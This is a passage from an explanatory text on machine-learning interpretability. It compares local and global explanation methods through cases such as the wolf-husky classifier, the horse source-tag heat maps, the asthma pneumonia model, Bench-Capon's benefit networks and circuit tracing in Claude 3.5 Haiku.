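SP-LIME was tested on the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting". That classifier was right on 94.0 percent of held-out messages, and a version trained on cleaned data was right on 88.6 percent. On web pages about the same two subjects, the original was right 57.3 percent of the time and the cleaned version 69.0 percent, so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. Crowd workers who read explanations of a few documents mostly picked the better one, and they did so more often when SP-LIME had chosen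 the documents than when the choice was random.

This method's weakness is that it counts a feature as covered once it has appeared. An explanation of one approval might show that savings decided the outcome. The program would then be less likely to show savings again, and the inspector might never learn that savings make no difference to an applicant with a missed payment and no repayment record. Features that matter in only a few cases also get a low importance and may not appear at all.

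### Huskies and wolves

In a well-known experiment from the same article, Ribeiro and colleagues chose the cases themselves. They trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on only 20 photographs, picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

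Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were on a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
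|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. The fault was also very easy to find, because it affected every prediction and two of the ten pictures were counterexamples to the idea that the classifier recognised animals. The experiment is good evidence that explanations help people see a fault in the cases they are shown, but it doesn't show how they would find one that affects only some decisions.

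### Sorting heat maps into groups

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a fault in a classifier that recognised horses accurately and was trained on a public set of 9,963 photographs. They made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's output backwards, layer by layer, until each pixel has a share of it. For some horse pictures, the largest share went to the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. The paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching its trainer's reactions.

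About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Removing it greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" answer, and pasting one onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag had almost no effect on a neural network trained for the same task.

If someone explained one random horse picture, the chance that it had no tag would be 80 percent. With ten pictures, the chance of seeing no tag would fall to 0.8¹⁰, or 11 percent. But if a behavior of the classifier affected only one picture in a hundred, ten random explanations would miss it 90 percent of the time.

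Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed a way to examine all the heat maps together, called spectral relevance analysis:

1. Make a heat map for every picture of interest.
2. Shrink the heat maps to the same shape and size.
3. Measure how similar each pair is, and divide the maps into groups with strong similarities inside them and weak ones between them.
4. Use the gaps between certain numbers calculated from the similarities (eigenvalues) to judge whether the groups are clearly separate.
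5. Have a person look at the groups.

For the horse pictures, the analysis found four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. In the other two, it relied on the source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

People had already found the tag by looking at individual heat maps, although this result is often described as its discovery. A better argument for grouping comes from the neural network. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected its heat maps for all 20 kinds of object by hand without noticing anything wrong with aeroplanes. Grouping the heat maps then showed that the network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added at the edges to make pictures square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's answers.

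The 2026 reproducibility study tried the method on handwritten digits, with half of the zeros coloured red and all the other digits white. The heat maps for zeros formed two distinct groups, one for decisions based on colour and one for decisions based on shape.

The method compares heat maps by where the important pixels are, which is probably why the tag produced two groups instead of one. A tag that could appear anywhere in the picture might not form a clear group. A person still has to recognise that a group is a problem, which is easier for a source tag than for an unfamiliar pattern in a medical scan.

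### Adding up scores, and how they cancel

For data in tables, a common approach is to calculate Shapley values for every row and combine them. This used to take too long, but Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, found a way to calculate the values exactly and quickly for models made of decision trees. They applied it to a model that used 79 features to predict the risk of death over about 20 years for 14,407 Americans.

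The usual summary is a bar chart of the average size of each feature's Shapley values, ignoring their sign. This average can't distinguish a feature that matters slightly for everyone from one that matters a lot for a few people. A feature that adds 50 points of risk for one person in a thousand averages 0.05 points, less than a feature that moves everybody by a tenth of a point. Lundberg and colleagues instead plot each person's Shapley value for a feature as a dot. In the mortality model, many medical tests had a long tail of dots toward higher risk, so tests with little overall importance greatly raised the predicted risk for some people.

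Keeping the signs before averaging causes a different problem. A rule from Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, shows how effects can cancel. An invented benefit helps pensioners pay for visits to a spouse in hospital. If the spouse is an in-patient, the claimant must live within a certain distance, say 50 miles. If the spouse is an out-patient, the claimant must live further away than that. Suppose that the four combinations are equally common and everyone meets the other conditions. Half of the claims then succeed, and the Shapley values relative to that average are:

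| Spouse | Home | Decision | Score for distance | Score for patient type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-patient | Near | Granted | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| In-patient | Far | Refused | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Out-patient | Near | Refused | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Out-patient | Far | Granted | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Living near the hospital scores +0.25 for one claimant and −0.25 for another, so its average score is 0, even though switching between near and far would reverse each of these decisions. The average of the absolute scores is 0.25, which shows that distance matters but not in which direction it affects a decision.

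If the baseline is the whole population and the features are independent, each feature's signed Shapley values average to zero over that population, whatever the model does, so we can't learn anything about the model from these averages.

One remedy is to separate a feature's own effect from its effect in combination with another feature. Lundberg and colleagues calculate these combined effects, called interaction values, for trees. In the table, distance and patient type each have a separate effect of 0, and their interaction accounts for the whole result. In the mortality model, the same method showed that high blood pressure raised predicted risk more when it began early in life.

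Averaging causes a similar problem with images. Lapuschkin and colleagues' network recognised some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow, but averaging the heat maps of all the ships shows only that the middle of the picture matters.

Combined scores can also help people monitor a model in use. Lundberg and colleagues took a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take and divided its error, instead of its output, among the features. As a test, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but the share of the error due to one of the rooms changed sharply when the swap began. The same check also uncovered a real fault, a temporary problem with the hospital's electronic records that had affected some procedures under general anaesthesia.

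### Merging rules for single cases

Rules can be merged as well as scores. Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, start with a rule for each of many decisions and repeatedly combine the two most similar sets of rules. They measure similarity by the cases the sets cover:

similarity = cases covered by both sets ÷ cases covered by at least one.

The program keeps a merged set only if it scores at least as well on a measure that rewards both simplicity and agreement with the model. If not, it tries the next most similar pair. When no merge helps, it stops and discards the rules that agree least with the model.

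At the bank, one approval might produce the rule "income, repayment record and no missed payment" and another "income, savings and no missed payment". If all combinations of inputs are equally common, each rule covers four of the 32 possible applicants. Two applicants fit both rules and six fit at least one, so the rules' similarity is 2/6. Both rules are always right, and keeping them both preserves that guarantee. A shorter replacement, "income and no missed payment", would also cover people with neither a repayment record nor savings, whom the unit refuses. It would be wrong for a quarter of the people it covers.

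Merging also can't recover a rule that none of the explained cases revealed. If nobody in the bank's records had been approved despite a missed payment, the merged rules might never show that a repayment record and savings together can outweigh a missed payment.

Setzu and colleagues designed the method to work even when the original data are unavailable, which could make it useful to people who have only their letters from a bank. *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) can start from any method that identifies the important features of single decisions, and choose whichever gives the best general rules. It produced suitable rules for nearly all of 700 models on 14 data sets.

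### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but the project decided not to use them on patients, for reasons Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

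According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, another model trained on the data, a set of readable rules, learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The researchers asked the doctors about this, and they thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma usually went straight into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have removed the treatment that kept their risk low.

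Caruana and colleagues assumed that the neural networks had also learned to treat asthma as protective. They could have corrected this, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. The project used logistic regression instead. That model also treated asthma as protective, but they could fix it by changing one weight.

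Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on another 4,352. It had 56 terms, some for single features and some for pairs, and was slightly better at ranking patients by risk than logistic regression or a random forest. Its graph for asthma again showed a lower risk, as did its graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Nobody had noticed the last two patterns in the original study, and Caruana and colleagues suspected they had the same cause as the asthma pattern.

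One patient's explanation could have revealed the asthma pattern if the patient had asthma and the explanation listed every term, because the additive model's asthma term lowers risk by the same amount for every patient with asthma. A list of only the most important reasons for a high risk would have left that term out. Caruana and colleagues give lists like that for three patients in a different model, which predicted who would return to hospital within 30 days. Each list contains only the six terms, out of 4,456, that raised the patient's risk most.

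For a patient without asthma, the asthma term would probably have been too small to notice. Caruana and colleagues set each term to average zero over the training patients, so if a tenth of them had asthma and scored −0.3 for it, the rest would score about +0.03. Even for a patient with asthma, a sufficient reason could leave it out if other facts guaranteed a low predicted risk.

Even if an explanation of the neural network's prediction for one patient had given asthma a negative score, the reader could not have told whether asthma lowered the predicted risk for everyone or only in combination with that patient's other readings. Finding out would have required explanations for many patients with asthma, or running the network on their records with and without asthma listed.

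The general rule was easier to notice because nobody had to pick the right patient first. But the features described patients' histories, examinations, laboratory tests and X-rays, not the care they received afterwards, so no explanation of the model could have mentioned intensive care, and the doctors had to supply that information. Whether the pattern is a mistake also depends on the model's purpose. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says the unrepaired model is good for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen under normal care, but needs repair before it is used to guide treatment.

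### Right answers without the right conditions

Bench-Capon's hospital-visit benefit had six conditions. The claimant had to:

- be of pensionable age, 60 for women and 65 for men
- have paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years
- be the patient's spouse
- not be absent from the UK
- have no more than £3,000 in capital
- live at the right distance for the type of patient.

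Bench-Capon invented the benefit to check whether a network had learned the real rules. Twelve features determined eligibility, and another 52 were irrelevant. Half of the 2,400 training cases were eligible. Each of the others was designed to fail one of the six conditions, with equal numbers for each condition and the remaining features set at random.

Networks with one, two and three hidden layers were right on 99.25, 98.90 and 98.75 percent of 2,000 new cases. Bench-Capon then varied age from 0 to 100 in claims that met all the other conditions. The networks with one and two hidden layers approved people of almost any age. Age had some effect on the decisions of the network with three, but its age threshold was far too low and differed by 15 years between men and women instead of five. The condition on distance and patient type had no effect on the decisions of any of the networks.

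They could do this and still be right 99 percent of the time because most ineligible claimants failed several conditions. Suppose a network checks only four of the six conditions. Of 1,200 ineligible cases, it catches the 800 designed to fail one of those four. Each of the four conditions also catches about half of the remaining cases by chance, reducing the other 400 to 200, 100, 50 and finally 25, which leaves 25 mistakes in 2,400 cases.

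When ineligible claimants failed only one condition, the networks' accuracy fell to between 72 and 77 percent. Bench-Capon then trained new networks on such cases. Those with one and two hidden layers reached about 98 percent on the harder test, and their thresholds were closer to the correct ones, although women still qualified at 45 and men at 50. On the original test, they scored 99.25 and 99.00 percent, almost the same as before, so there was hardly any difference in that test's scores between networks that ignored two conditions and networks that had roughly learned them.

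Explanations of refusals would not have exposed the fault. If a network refused a 40-year-old who was also absent from the UK, "absent from the UK" would be a true account of its decision and a correct legal reason. Explaining an approval would have revealed more, because a sufficient reason for it might list the contributions, marriage, residence and capital, but not age. Only someone who knew the law could see from that one explanation that a condition was missing. A short list of the most important features would not have helped, because age could have been left off just for being less important than the features listed.

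Bench-Capon also tried to find the important features by training a network in reverse, from the decision to the features. A feature with no influence should have scored near 0.5. Being a spouse scored 0.995 and absence from the UK 0.016, both far from 0.5. Distance scored 0.56 and patient type 0.409, because eligible claimants can live near or far and have a spouse of either type, so the opposite effects cancelled, as in the table of Shapley values. One of the irrelevant features scored 0.776, almost the same as age at 0.779.

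Other researchers used the same benefit in 2005 and 2009 and also failed to recover all six conditions. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the original experiment with modern software, training each kind of network 50 times. Average accuracy was again about 99 percent. It was only 50 to 53 percent on cases where only age and sex decided the answer. On cases where only distance and patient type did, it was 50 percent, which a network could get by approving everyone.

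Increasing the training set to 50,000 cases of the original kind raised general accuracy to 99.8 percent, but accuracy on the two special tests was still only 60 to 67 percent. Training on 50,000 cases that each failed a single condition worked much better, and the networks then learned the correct age thresholds.

Steging and colleagues found a similar fault in networks trained on a real law, the Dutch rules on when someone must pay for damage. They reduced the law to ten true-or-false features, which allow 1,024 cases. Networks trained on about a third of these cases were right on 98 to 99 percent of a general test. But when the act could not be attributed to the person and all the other conditions held, networks with three hidden layers wrongly predicted that payment was due about 87.5 percent of the time.

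They recommend writing a separate set of test cases for each condition, much as programmers test each part of a program. This is the most direct way to check conditions that somebody already knows. It can't reveal an unexpected pattern like the one for asthma, because nobody would think to write a test for it.

### Tracing one prompt through a language model

Researchers who study language models also choose between explaining one answer and describing a mechanism that works across many prompts. In 2025, Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* presented a method for tracing single prompts, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applied it to Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method produces an attribution graph, which is a diagram of the steps between one prompt and the model's next word.

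To make such a diagram, researchers train a replacement for parts of the model, built from units that are each meant to respond to a recognisable idea. They run the prompt, calculate how strongly each active unit affected the others and the answer, and remove the connections that had little effect. They then test the diagram by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, units for Dallas activated units for Texas, which combined with units for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model produced "Sacramento" instead. The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route was only part of the explanation.

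An attribution graph is valid only for the prompt it was built for. It keeps the model's attention pattern, which controls how information moves between words, fixed as it was for that prompt, and adds corrections wherever the replacement model differs from the original. Without such corrections, the replacement for a smaller model chose the same next word as the original only about half the time. The researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

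Some parts of these traces recur. When the model added 36 and 59, one unit responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The same unit was active in texts with no written sum, including citations where the model had to work out a journal's year from its volume. Prompts for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese also shared many units. But finding a unit in several traces doesn't show when the model will use it, or what the model might do instead. The researchers also tried to read general connections between units directly from the weights, but found many strong ones that had little effect because the units were rarely active together.

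Later work described more general mechanisms by studying narrow tasks over many prompts. Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width, and found that the model tracks the number of characters in the current line. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trained small models in which most weights were zero. For tasks such as closing a quotation with the matching mark, the researchers could isolate a few connected units that were enough for the whole family of prompts. Such models need much more computing to match the ability of ordinary ones.

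A moderator who has traced why a model called one message abusive can check how general the mechanism is, much as Bench-Capon checked the age condition. The moderator can suppress the same units while running the model on several hundred other messages it calls abusive, and count how many of those classifications change.
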